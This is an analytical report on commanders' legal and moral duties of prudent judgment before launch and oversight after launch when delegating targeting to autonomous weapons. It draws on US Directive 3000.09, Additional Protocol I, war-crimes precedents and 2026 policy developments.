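# Commanders' Duties of Judgment and Oversight When Decisions Are Delegated to Autonomous Weapons

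## Commanders, autonomous weapons and what is delegated

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The US Navy had a mine that worked this way by 1979, air defences on ships and on land followed in the 1980s, and Russia has recently sent drones into Ukraine that reportedly find and attack targets on their own. Officers who order such weapons into use must judge carefully before using force and oversee it afterwards, duties that are far older than the weapons. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers disagree about how those duties apply when a machine makes the last choices before a strike.

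Suppose an enemy unit is hiding mobile missile launchers in open country. Its crews fire and then drive off before an aircraft can reach them. A commander who knows only roughly where they are orders the launch of a loitering weapon, a small winged munition that flies over an area searching for targets. The US military developed and tested one for this job after the 1991 Gulf War, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS). Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, describes it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. LOCAAS could fly out as far as 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles (well over twice the area of Manhattan) and destroy any object whose signature matched an entry in its library of approved targets.

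The launch is the activation, the human act that sets the weapon searching. By that point the commander has chosen:

- to use force here at all, and to use this weapon for it
- the class of target, which is missile launchers as the library describes them
- the box, and how long the weapon may search it
- the moment of launch, and with it how fresh her information is about who else is in the box

The weapon's programmed limits are the target class, the area, the time and the rules of engagement. Within those limits, the weapon determines whether a shape its sensor detects is a launcher, which launcher to attack if it finds several, and exactly where and when the warhead detonates.

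At the moment of the strike, nobody checks whether a family has parked next to the launcher. A weapon that compares signatures with a library has no step for weighing bystanders, so they are considered only if the commander allowed for them when she set the search area. Similar worries kept LOCAAS out of service. Defense Department leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or search time grew. A data link to an operator would have helped, but it would have cost more and given an enemy a new weakness to exploit.

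### Three kinds of weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress. The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. They classify weapons by who selects the target, not by how sophisticated the machine is.

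A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. One example is the CBU-105, an air-dropped munition that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An operator selects a group of armoured vehicles, and the dispenser guides itself over them and releases 40 small submunitions called skeets. Each skeet then uses laser and infrared sensors to choose a vehicle from the group the operator has already decided to attack.

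The classification depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as such a group, but not a type of tank. "Any missile launcher in this box" describes a type, so the targets of LOCAAS are not a specific target group.

An **autonomous weapon system** selects its own targets after activation. LOCAAS would have done this, and the CAPTOR mine, which entered service, did. CAPTOR was anchored in deep water, and its sonar filtered out surface ships and listened for submarines. When it detected a hostile submarine, it released a homing torpedo. CAPTOR fits the definition of an autonomous weapon system in Directive 3000.09, but the directive does not cover it because it excludes mines. CAPTOR also shows that more autonomy does not always mean more danger. It needed no human supervision once in place, yet Work rates its risk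 of a mistaken attack as extremely low because there were no civilian objects where it operated and friendly submarines knew to keep away.

An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets by itself, while an operator watches and can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Army's Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, has an automatic mode of this kind. So does Aegis, the combat system aboard the USS Vincennes when that ship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Designers added these modes because a large missile raid can overwhelm human operators.

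Much of the public debate uses different terms, which the Congressional Research Service matches to the directive's categories. A human is "in the loop" when the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself but a person monitors it and can halt it. A human is "out of the loop" when the weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention after activation. The last phrase can mislead, because the commander who launches LOCAAS is out of the loop in this sense but has still decided most of what will determine whether the attack goes well.

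### Where the categories blur

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a mid-2026 article on a legal and policy website, describes a hard case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. This attack looks semi-autonomous, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, it is operating much as LOCAAS did, and the commander never chose to activate that kind of weapon. The directive does not settle how cohesive a target group must be. A commander who expects the enemy to move therefore has to decide beforehand whether the drones should search for scattered targets or abandon the attack.

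The category depends on orders as well as engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But in practice an operator makes the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. The same hardware could presumably run in either mode, so a commander, or someone above her, also chooses the mode.

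There is also a dispute about what counts as the "weapon". *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This seems right for judging a commander's duties. If the definition covered only the munition, a missile that flies to a set of coordinates would seem fully under human control, even if software chose the coordinates and nobody checked them.

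It is hard to determine how much of this is already in use. Ukrainian intelligence has described the Russian V2U drone, which appeared in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly carry out a whole attack without an operator. But CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can be given only a goal and work out everything else, though Russia has come closest.

American policy is moving in the same direction. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without releasing it. The doctrine anticipates a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible,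 since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official described current practice. Also in June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version was public by early December 2026, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

### Authority passes down, responsibility stays

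To delegate is to give someone or something the authority or task of making a choice that would otherwise be one's own. Armed forces could not function without delegation, because a general cannot aim every gun and a ship's captain has to sleep. It is tolerable because of the military rule that commanders remain responsible for the choices they delegate.

Under Article 0802 of the 1990 US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer may delegate authority to subordinates for the execution of details but remains responsible for the whole command. The article calls that responsibility absolute, with narrow exceptions. The US Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026), in force since April, lists authority and responsibility as the key elements of command. Army doctrine accordingly holds that one person commands, and that only that person bears total responsibility for what the command does or fails to do.

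Other governments have accepted at least the core of this for machines. In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons and force. Work's paper for CNAS proposes a stricter rule that no one can ever transfer that responsibility to a machine. The 2026 White House memorandum also holds commanders at every level "responsible and accountable" as AI spreads, but that passage concerns privacy and civil liberties, so it is weak evidence about targeting.

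The older rule was designed for human subordinates, as the duties that the U.S. Army regulation attaches to command clearly show. Commanders must set a good example, be vigilant in inspecting the conduct of the persons under them, suppress immoral practices and correct the guilty. They must also train their soldiers and build a climate of trust. These duties shape what subordinates will do when nobody is watching, which is a large part of why it seems fair to hold the commander accountable for their conduct. Most of these duties don't apply to a munition. A commander cannot inspire or punish LOCAAS, and she probably did not help write its target library.

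Pyle (2019), in *The Culture of Command*, a paper by a US Navy lawyer at the Naval War College, examines this difficulty through a real accident. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a merchant ship near Japan, and seven sailors died. The captain had gone to bed. The officers on watch misidentified the other ship and held their course, and the officer in charge did not call the captain, though Navy procedure required it. The Navy still removed the captain from command and brought court-martial charges against him. Pyle then imagines the same case, except that the captain leaves an automated navigation system engaged, as the regulations allow, and the system makes the same misidentification. She sees no reason why the captain should be less responsible. She argues that a machine, which responds as programmed, is more predictable than sailors, who have moods and sometimes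 break rules, so captains who answer for their sailors should also answer for the machine.

That argument works only if the captain can predict what the machine will do, which may not be the case. A program can follow its rules perfectly and still surprise an officer who has never seen how it handles an unusual ship. Pyle also quotes the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who thinks the analogy is mistaken. Leveringhaus points out that command responsibility, the criminal liability of superiors for their subordinates' crimes, governs relations between humans. Machines are not soldiers and have no place in a chain of authority and obedience.

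Leveringhaus is right that a weapon is not a subordinate, but it is less clear that this reduces the commander's responsibility. An artillery officer is responsible for a shell even though the shell is not a soldier. The commander does, however, lose a subordinate who could share the blame, as the officer of the deck could on the Fitzgerald. When LOCAAS picks the wrong vehicle, the only other people who could be held responsible are those who designed, tested, approved and launched it.

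### Answering, deserving blame and facing a penalty

This report has so far used "responsible" in several senses, and much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons comes from failing to distinguish them. **Answerability** is the obligation to account for an outcome, whether or not one is at fault. **Culpability** is deserving blame for breaching a duty without excuse. **Liability** is being open to a legal sanction, such as punishment or an order to pay compensation.

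Answerability, culpability and liability were separate matters for the captain of the Fitzgerald. He was answerable from the moment of impact because it was his ship, and he lost his command because of the collision. People in the Navy disagreed about whether he was culpable. He made none of the decisions that night, so his culpability depends on things like how well he had trained his watch officers. As for liability, he escaped a criminal penalty because the Navy eventually dismissed all the charges for reasons unrelated to their substance. The dismissal did not settle whether he was to blame.

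The military rule about delegation determines who must answer to an inquiry, but little else. It does not establish that this person did anything wrong or that a court could convict them.

### The two questions

In the example of the commander and her 62 square miles, a civilian drives a heavy crane truck into the area, and its signature is close enough to a launcher's that the weapon attacks. This is an error within limits, because the weapon worked as designed and stayed within the set area, time and target class. The Department of Defense would call it an unintended engagement. Under its directive, the department aims to reduce such events to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, but does not promise to eliminate them. The commander therefore used an approved weapon in an approved way, knowing that some small share of attacks would go wrong. Does such an error relieve her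 of responsibility, and if so, of answerability, culpability or liability?

Now suppose the weapon almost never does this. It has flown hundreds of missions without hitting a wrong target, and the operator assigned to watch it has never had a reason to step in. Watching takes people and attention that the commander could use elsewhere, and an operator who interferes might well do worse than the machine. Is there a level of reliability at which the commander's duty to oversee the weapon ends?

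## The duty of prudent judgment before activation

Whether the commander deserves blame for the crane truck depends first on what she did before launching. Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts the basic duties described here as binding. No treaty adds special rules for autonomous weapons, so a commander who launches one is under the same general rules as a commander who orders an artillery strike. In November 2026 a conference of states in Geneva agreed only to keep working on the subject for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

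### What the law requires before an attack

Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on civilians. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one. Lawyers call these prohibitions the rule of distinction. The same article contains the rule of proportionality, which prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

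Article 57(2)(a) turns these rules into tasks for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it
- refrain from launching an attack if they can expect excessive civilian harm

When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, considering both humanitarian and military factors. Looking at the box first is feasible if the commander has a surveillance drone free and the launchers are likely to stay put for an hour, but probably not if the only drone is 200 miles away and the launchers are about to fire.

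The duty to take precautions is separate from proportionality. Even if the civilian harm from a strike would not be excessive, the commander must take any practicable step that would reduce it, such as launching an hour later, when a road will be empty.

All of these duties fall on people. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that an inanimate object could not take on an obligation. The question is therefore whether a commander can comply with the rule of proportionality while using LOCAAS, rather than whether LOCAAS itself can comply. The weapon does not need to weigh the expected harm to bystanders if she has adequately weighed it herself. But if the weapon cannot do this and she cannot do it in advance, she may not lawfully launch.

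The phrase "plan or decide upon" can cover several people, some of whom may be junior. Switzerland originally accepted the duties in Article 57(2) only for officers at battalion level and above, but later withdrew that reservation. The person who decides upon an attack with small loitering weapons could easily be a lieutenant.

### Judging the decision by what the commander knew

Courts judge an attack by how the situation appeared to the commander at the time, not by how it turned out. The usual authority for this is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, so he ordered the evacuation of the province of Finnmark and the destruction of anything that could shelter or supply them. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried him with other generals in the Hostages trial. The judges accepted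 that, in hindsight, the destruction might well have been unnecessary, but they acquitted him of this charge because the situation as it appeared to him allowed him to conclude honestly that it was necessary.

Rendulic's case concerned the destruction of property by a retreating army, so it is only an indirect precedent for attacks that kill civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a closer precedent in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

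One of the incidents was the shelling of a football match in the suburb of Dobrinja in June 1993. Although a significant number of soldiers were there, the judges found that attacking a crowd of about 200 people, many of them children, would clearly have been excessive.

The Rendulic ruling emphasises honesty and the Galić judgment emphasises reasonableness, but the two standards overlap because the Nuremberg judges also expected a general to consider all the factors and existing possibilities before he acted. A commander does not meet that expectation if she sincerely believes a target area is empty only because she never asked.

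The standard therefore excuses a commander who reasonably relied on intelligence that turned out to be false, or who made a defensible choice in a close case, but not one who ignored information she had, failed to make practicable checks, or misunderstood the law. Rendulic was sentenced to 20 years in prison for other crimes, including reprisal killings in Yugoslavia.

In the crane truck case, the commander is answerable for the strike but probably not culpable if weeks of surveillance had shown no civilian vehicles in the box and tests had given no sign that the weapon confuses cranes with launchers. She is much more likely to be culpable if her staff had a map with a construction site marked on it.

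It is hard to decide which information about the weapon counts as "available". Neither judgment concerned a machine that selects its own targets. Suppose a test report held in a program office in another country lists crane trucks among the objects the weapon is known to confuse with launchers. It seems unreasonable to expect a field commander to read raw test data, but quite reasonable to expect her to ask what the weapon might mistake for a launcher, and to expect its suppliers to have an answer ready.

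### Setting limits instead of choosing targets

A commander who orders a strike on a particular building can look at pictures of the building. A commander who activates LOCAAS has no particular launcher to look at. She has to make her legal judgment through the settings she chooses:

- **Target type.** She verifies a description rather than an object, so she needs to know what else fits the description.
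- **Area.** She needs to know who and what is likely to be inside it, including people who have nothing to do with the enemy unit.
- **Duration.** She has to estimate how long her information will stay good enough to rely on.
- **Conditions.** She decides in what weather, light or traffic the weapon may search, and what should make it give up.

It is easy to underestimate how much the traffic in an area can change during a search. A square search area of 62 square miles is about eight miles across, so a truck at 40 miles an hour crosses it in about 12 minutes. In a half-hour search, the traffic on a through road could be completely replaced more than twice, and the last vehicles the weapon examines may have been well outside the area when the commander studied it.

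She also has to know how the weapon behaves in this place. Even a weapon that very rarely mistakes a truck for a launcher is a poor choice beside a busy motorway, because so many trucks will pass in front of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, Anews reports, has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules protecting civilians. This is a serious objection to using a weapon whose behaviour in the area is unknown, but it has less force against CAPTOR, which had little nearby to hit by mistake.

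Commanders were setting limits of this kind long before autonomous weapons. Air-defence crews often have seconds to decide whether to fire, so their superiors give them a standing order in advance. American doctrine has three:

| Order | What the crew may fire at | What happens to an unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a specific order | The crew holds fire |
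| Weapons tight | Aircraft that the crew has identified as hostile | The crew holds fire |
| Weapons free | Any aircraft that the crew has not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |

A commander who picks a weapons control order is choosing which mistakes to risk. Under weapons tight, some enemy aircraft will get through because nobody identified them in time. Weapons free lets fewer through, but the crew may shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, so it is sensible only where the commander has good reason to think that everything unidentified is an enemy. She makes a similar choice when she accepts the designers' threshold for how closely a shape must match the target library before LOCAAS attacks it, or changes that threshold if the weapon allows it.

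These orders are good evidence that a commander can act lawfully without approving each target, but weaker evidence that the settings she would give a crew are also prudent for a machine. A crew under weapons free can notice that a blip is flying along an airline route at the scheduled time, and hold fire because they understand the order's purpose. They can radio for advice, and the commander can change the order to "hold" for every battery at once. LOCAAS without a data link can do none of this. Crews do get tired and frightened, while a machine applies the same threshold in its tenth hour as in its first. Still, part of the safety of a loose order to humans comes from restraint that nobody wrote down. A commander who gives the same order to a machine has to work out beforehand when a crew would hold fire, or set narrower limits to compensate.

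### Can one judgment of proportionality cover a whole search?

A pilot about to drop a bomb can compare the expected civilian harm with the value of one target at one moment. The commander in the LOCAAS case has to make that comparison at launch, for a strike that could come at any time during the search. Lawyers disagree about whether a comparison made at launch is good enough.

The case for letting commanders judge proportionality only once, at launch, starts from the wording of the rule, which concerns the harm an attacker may *expect*. Commanders already make such forecasts for artillery barrages that last for hours. Britain also declared when it ratified Additional Protocol I that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. If the launch and everything that follows are one attack, one careful judgment at launch should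 be enough.

One objection is that this defines an "attack" too broadly. Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the Protocol's article on reviewing new weapons, has argued that the law requires human judgment over individual attacks, and that this requirement loses its meaning if an attack can be very long or very large. The Protocol's Article 51(5)(a) offers some support, since it prohibits bombardments that treat several clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. The military advantage of destroying a target can also change while the weapon is searching. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire at a city gives a far greater advantage than destroying one that has already fired and has no missiles left, and the weapon may not be able to distinguish between them.

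An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. LOCAAS will search for 30 minutes and is equally likely to find a launcher at any point. For the first 20 minutes the roads are empty. Then a shift ends at a quarry, and during the last ten minutes any strike would be expected to kill six workers on their way home. Averaged over the whole search, the expected toll is two deaths:

(20/30 × 0) + (10/30 × 6) = 2

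Suppose the commander reasonably thinks that up to three civilian deaths would not be excessive for one launcher. (No court uses a number like this, but it keeps the example simple.) The search as a whole then passes, because the average number of expected deaths is within that limit. But if she were choosing the target herself at minute 25, she would expect six deaths and would have to hold fire.

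The duty to take precautions resolves much of this. The commander knows when the shift ends, so she can limit the search to 20 minutes. This shortens the search by a third and removes all of the expected deaths. If she can give up that time, Article 57(2)(a) requires her to do so, regardless of the average.

It seems possible to judge proportionality for a whole search, but only if the commander divides the time wherever she can foresee that conditions will change. Each part should be proportionate on its own. She can account for events she cannot foresee, such as a lone driver taking a wrong turn, only in the general estimate. On this view, the length of a search matters less than how much the area changes. CAPTOR could wait for months under a single judgment, while ten minutes might be too long near a school when classes end. If she cannot make a sensible estimate, she has no basis for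 concluding that the attack is proportionate, so she should not launch it. If nobody can reach the weapon, she cannot rely on the separate duty to suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

### What American policy adds

Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in 2023, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. (The Congressional Research Service explains that the department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Recent documents use either name.) The directive contains two standards that people often treat as one.

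The better-known standard requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It applies mainly to the people who build, test and approve the weapons. A separate requirement applies to commanders and anyone else who authorises, directs or carries out the use of such a weapon. They must do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

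The directive does not define "appropriate" in either phrase. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it need not involve manual control. That flexibility is sensible for a policy that has to cover both Patriot batteries and loitering weapons. But the directive does not specify how much checking is enough, so a commander has to go back to the law and ask what a reasonable commander would do.

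The directive is more useful for the information it should give the commander. Training and doctrine must ensure that commanders understand what a weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it. The weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input. A weapon like LOCAAS would also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that its design and intended use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

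That approval covers only particular missions, environments and types of target, and a modified weapon that differs substantially in any of these needs a new review. The directive also tells combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or field, to use each weapon in a manner consistent with its design and testing. A commander who launches a weapon over farmland after it was tested in open desert therefore cannot defend the decision by the approval alone if the weapon hits a tractor. Even when the terrain matches, the reviewers cannot know who will be in the area when the commander launches the weapon. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

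Commanders rely on the teams that build these systems to find out how they fail before they are used, but those teams may not always follow the Pentagon's own guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, including some weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

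### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first", published as a memo of the Department of War (2026). Two months later, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

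The memo's public text does not support that reading, since it mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment, though the memo also has a classified annex. In June the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, which would be odd if the memo had already removed the directive's central requirement. That month a defense official also cited the directive as current policy in a statement to the news site NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

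Human Rights Watch has better grounds for worrying about the direction of policy. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. Directive 3000.09 is a departmental policy, so on its face the board's authority seems broad enough to cover it. The memo also orders officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new strategy and to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

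None of this lowers the commander's legal duty, which comes from the law of war and which no department memo can waive. But her duty probably becomes harder to fulfil. If a weapon has had less testing, she knows less about what it will mistake for a launcher, and a reasonable commander should then set narrower limits. Officers under pressure to use new systems may not do so.

### The revision that has not appeared

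President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum ordering the update, on 5 June 2026, according to a letter about the directive from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). The 90-day deadline was therefore 3 September. The Pentagon had not released a revised directive by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). None was public by early December, so the revision's requirements for commanders are unknown.

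The White House wants the update to ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That wording suggests that commanders will stay in charge, but it does not specify how much judgment or care they must exercise. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "controllable", and defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If the revised directive applied that definition strictly to each weapon in flight, a LOCAAS without a data link would probably not meet it.

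Official statements do not settle the matter either. The official who spoke to NOTUS said, consistent with the law, that responsibility for lawful use rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The official also said that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under Directive 3000.09. If that means a person selects each target, it is wrong, because the directive expressly provides for autonomous weapons. American diplomats seem to want to keep that option. In September, IANS relayed a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced negotiators to drop from a proposed UN text a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets.

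The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April leaves a similar gap. It warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them, Bloomberg News reported. In his letter, Gallego asks some of the questions that such guidelines would need to answer, including what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how the Pentagon will stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into hitting civilians or friendly troops. The second question matters for a commander's choice of limits, because an enemy who learns what a weapon's library contains can try to make innocent objects match it.

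Congress may act first. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defense bill to ensure "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). The phrase alone would not tell a commander how carefully to check a search area, but the Barrier Removal Board could not waive a statutory requirement, as it could one in the directive. The provision's prospects are uncertain. The House passed its own version of the defense bill in July, but the Senate's stalled after a failed procedural vote. Committee staff were still negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027.

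## The duty of oversight after activation

A commander who launches LOCAAS on a half-hour search has predicted what will happen during that time, and she may be partly wrong. Her duty of oversight begins at launch and consists of four tasks, which are based on different rules in Additional Protocol I.

| Task | Main legal basis | What she can do if the weapon has no data link |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Article 57(1), which requires constant care to spare civilians, and by implication Article 57(2)(b) | Watch the area with a drone, without seeing what the weapon is about to attack |
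| Stepping in | Article 57(2)(b) | Nothing about this weapon, though she can hold back the next one |
| Investigating | Article 87, if someone may have broken the law | Examine the site and the launch records, but not the weapon, which has blown up |
| Correcting or withdrawing | Article 87, and Article 57(2)(a) for later attacks | Narrow the limits, retrain the crew or stop using the weapon |

Losing contact with the weapon removes one task almost entirely and leaves her with most of the others.

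### Cancelling an attack that has begun

Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Unlike the duties in Article 57(2)(a), this duty is not limited to those who plan or decide upon an attack, so it also binds a sergeant watching the drone feed, who may be the first to see a school bus enter the target area.

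The words "becomes apparent" leave a loophole, because a commander could avoid the duty by not monitoring the attack. The article does not expressly require her to monitor it. But the requirement of constant care makes it hard to defend a commander who has a drone over the box and ignores its pictures. It is less clear that she must take a drone away from a convoy that needs protection. Like her precautions before launch, the monitoring she owes seems to depend on what is practicable.

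The customary form of the rule, which also binds states outside the treaty, requires attackers to do everything *feasible* to cancel or suspend an attack. A weapon is therefore not unlawful just because nobody can stop it. Artillery, for example, is lawful even though nobody can recall a shell.

A harder question is whether a commander may choose a weapon she cannot stop when she has one she can. Suppose LOCAAS came in two versions, one with a data link. If both would find the launchers and she expects traffic, the linked version is a feasible precaution, and Article 57(2)(a) requires her to use it. If the enemy is jamming every frequency in the area, the link would not help. On this reading, the ability to stop a weapon is one precaution among several, and its importance depends on how much the area could change between launch and impact.

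### Investigating and correcting

Under Article 87, states must require their commanders to prevent breaches of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, suppress them where necessary and report them to the competent authorities. A commander who knows that people under her control have committed a breach, or are about to, must take steps to stop it and, where appropriate, start disciplinary or criminal proceedings.

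LOCAAS cannot commit a breach, so Article 87 applies only to the people involved in using it, such as a crew who doubled the size of the box without permission. If everyone did their job properly and the weapon still attacked the crane truck, there may be no breach to report. But the commander won't know whether there was one until someone has checked the settings, the intelligence and whatever data the weapon sent back.

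The last of the seven principles in Robert Work's paper for CNAS would require commanders to act on evidence that a weapon *may* be behaving contrary to expectations or to the law. It would also require armed forces to investigate every unintended attack on noncombatants. The possible causes Work lists include faulty design, inadequate testing, operator error, bad intelligence, malfunction and enemy spoofing. Investigators have to tell these apart because they need different remedies. For example, retraining the crew would not fix a faulty sensor.

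Work's principle is a nonbinding proposal, and it has a gap. Suppose the crane truck was empty and the weapon makes mistakes about as often as its makers predicted. Since nobody attacked a noncombatant and the weapon performed as expected, it is doubtful that the principle requires an investigation, even though the commander has just learned that the weapon can mistake a crane truck for a launcher.

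Article 57(2)(a) requires her to use what she now knows before the next launch, so hitting a second crane truck in the same district would be much harder to excuse than hitting the first. If she cannot find limits that deal with the problem, she should withdraw the weapon.

The cause of a strike on civilians can be hard to establish even when humans approve every target. In February 2026 a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base. It killed an estimated 120 children according to Bloomberg News, and at least 168 according to Iranian state media. The Pentagon announced an investigation. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026), a CNN report, says that US forces in that war used AI tools to flag potential targets, and that some Democrats in Congress asked whether AI was partly at fault. To answer them, investigators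 would need to know what the software recommended, if anything, and what the officers who approved the strike checked. Without records of this, investigators probably couldn't determine who is culpable, though they could still work out who is answerable.

### Work's case against constant supervision

Stepping in is the most disputed of the four tasks. The dispute is over whether a person must be able to stop an autonomous weapon at any moment until it strikes.

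Work treats live supervision of an autonomous weapon after activation as optional, depending on how and where the armed forces expect to use it. His principles require a human chain of command to guide and oversee every use of such weapons, and a human decision to begin any sequence of actions that may kill. Whoever authorises the attack must know enough about the weapon, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon may then finish the sequence without further human oversight, as long as it stays within its authorised bounds.

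Work uses the CBU-105 to defend this. The munition releases 40 skeets over a group of armoured vehicles, and they attack within seconds. If a human had to permit or abort each attack, the armed forces would need 40 operators, each watching a single skeet. Nobody has demanded such control over unguided bombs. Work fears that such a rule could push commanders back towards less precise weapons, which might kill more civilians.

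The CBU-105 example is a good argument against supervising every step, but it has little bearing on LOCAAS. The CBU-105 is semi-autonomous, so an operator has already chosen the group of vehicles, and the skeets ideally cover an area of 1,500 by 500 feet. The LOCAAS search box is more than 2,000 times as large, the search lasts far longer, and one operator could watch one weapon. Even with the CBU-105, one person could in principle call off the dispenser before it releases anything. Work accepts such checkpoints where they are "feasible and valuable". He also holds that humans must take responsibility for any significant uncertainty in a weapon's behaviour. A commander who gives up the ability to intervene therefore accepts more of the risk herself.

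### Can limits set in advance amount to control?

Work treats live control as something a commander can often do without. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, goes further and argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can reach it. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks the policy loop is what matters for control.

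Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. The people deploying it can keep it away from farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still out. They can also require several sensors to agree before an attack, raise the confidence threshold, or load a list of markings the weapon must never strike. Each of these steps narrows what the weapon might do.

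An autonomous weapon might still hit a bulldozer. Wood compares using such a weapon to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians could be inside. The soldier controls the grenade but not everything that follows. Wood calls such weapons "will-extending" because the user decides what to do and the machine carries it out.

He contrasts them with "will-offloading" systems, such as his main example, software that recommends targets for a human to approve. An officer who simply defers to the recommendations is in the loop for every strike but may decide very little. Counting how often a human presses a button is therefore a poor way to measure control.

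Wood attaches three conditions: the user must understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, the weapon must not keep learning in the field, and everyone involved must act in good faith.

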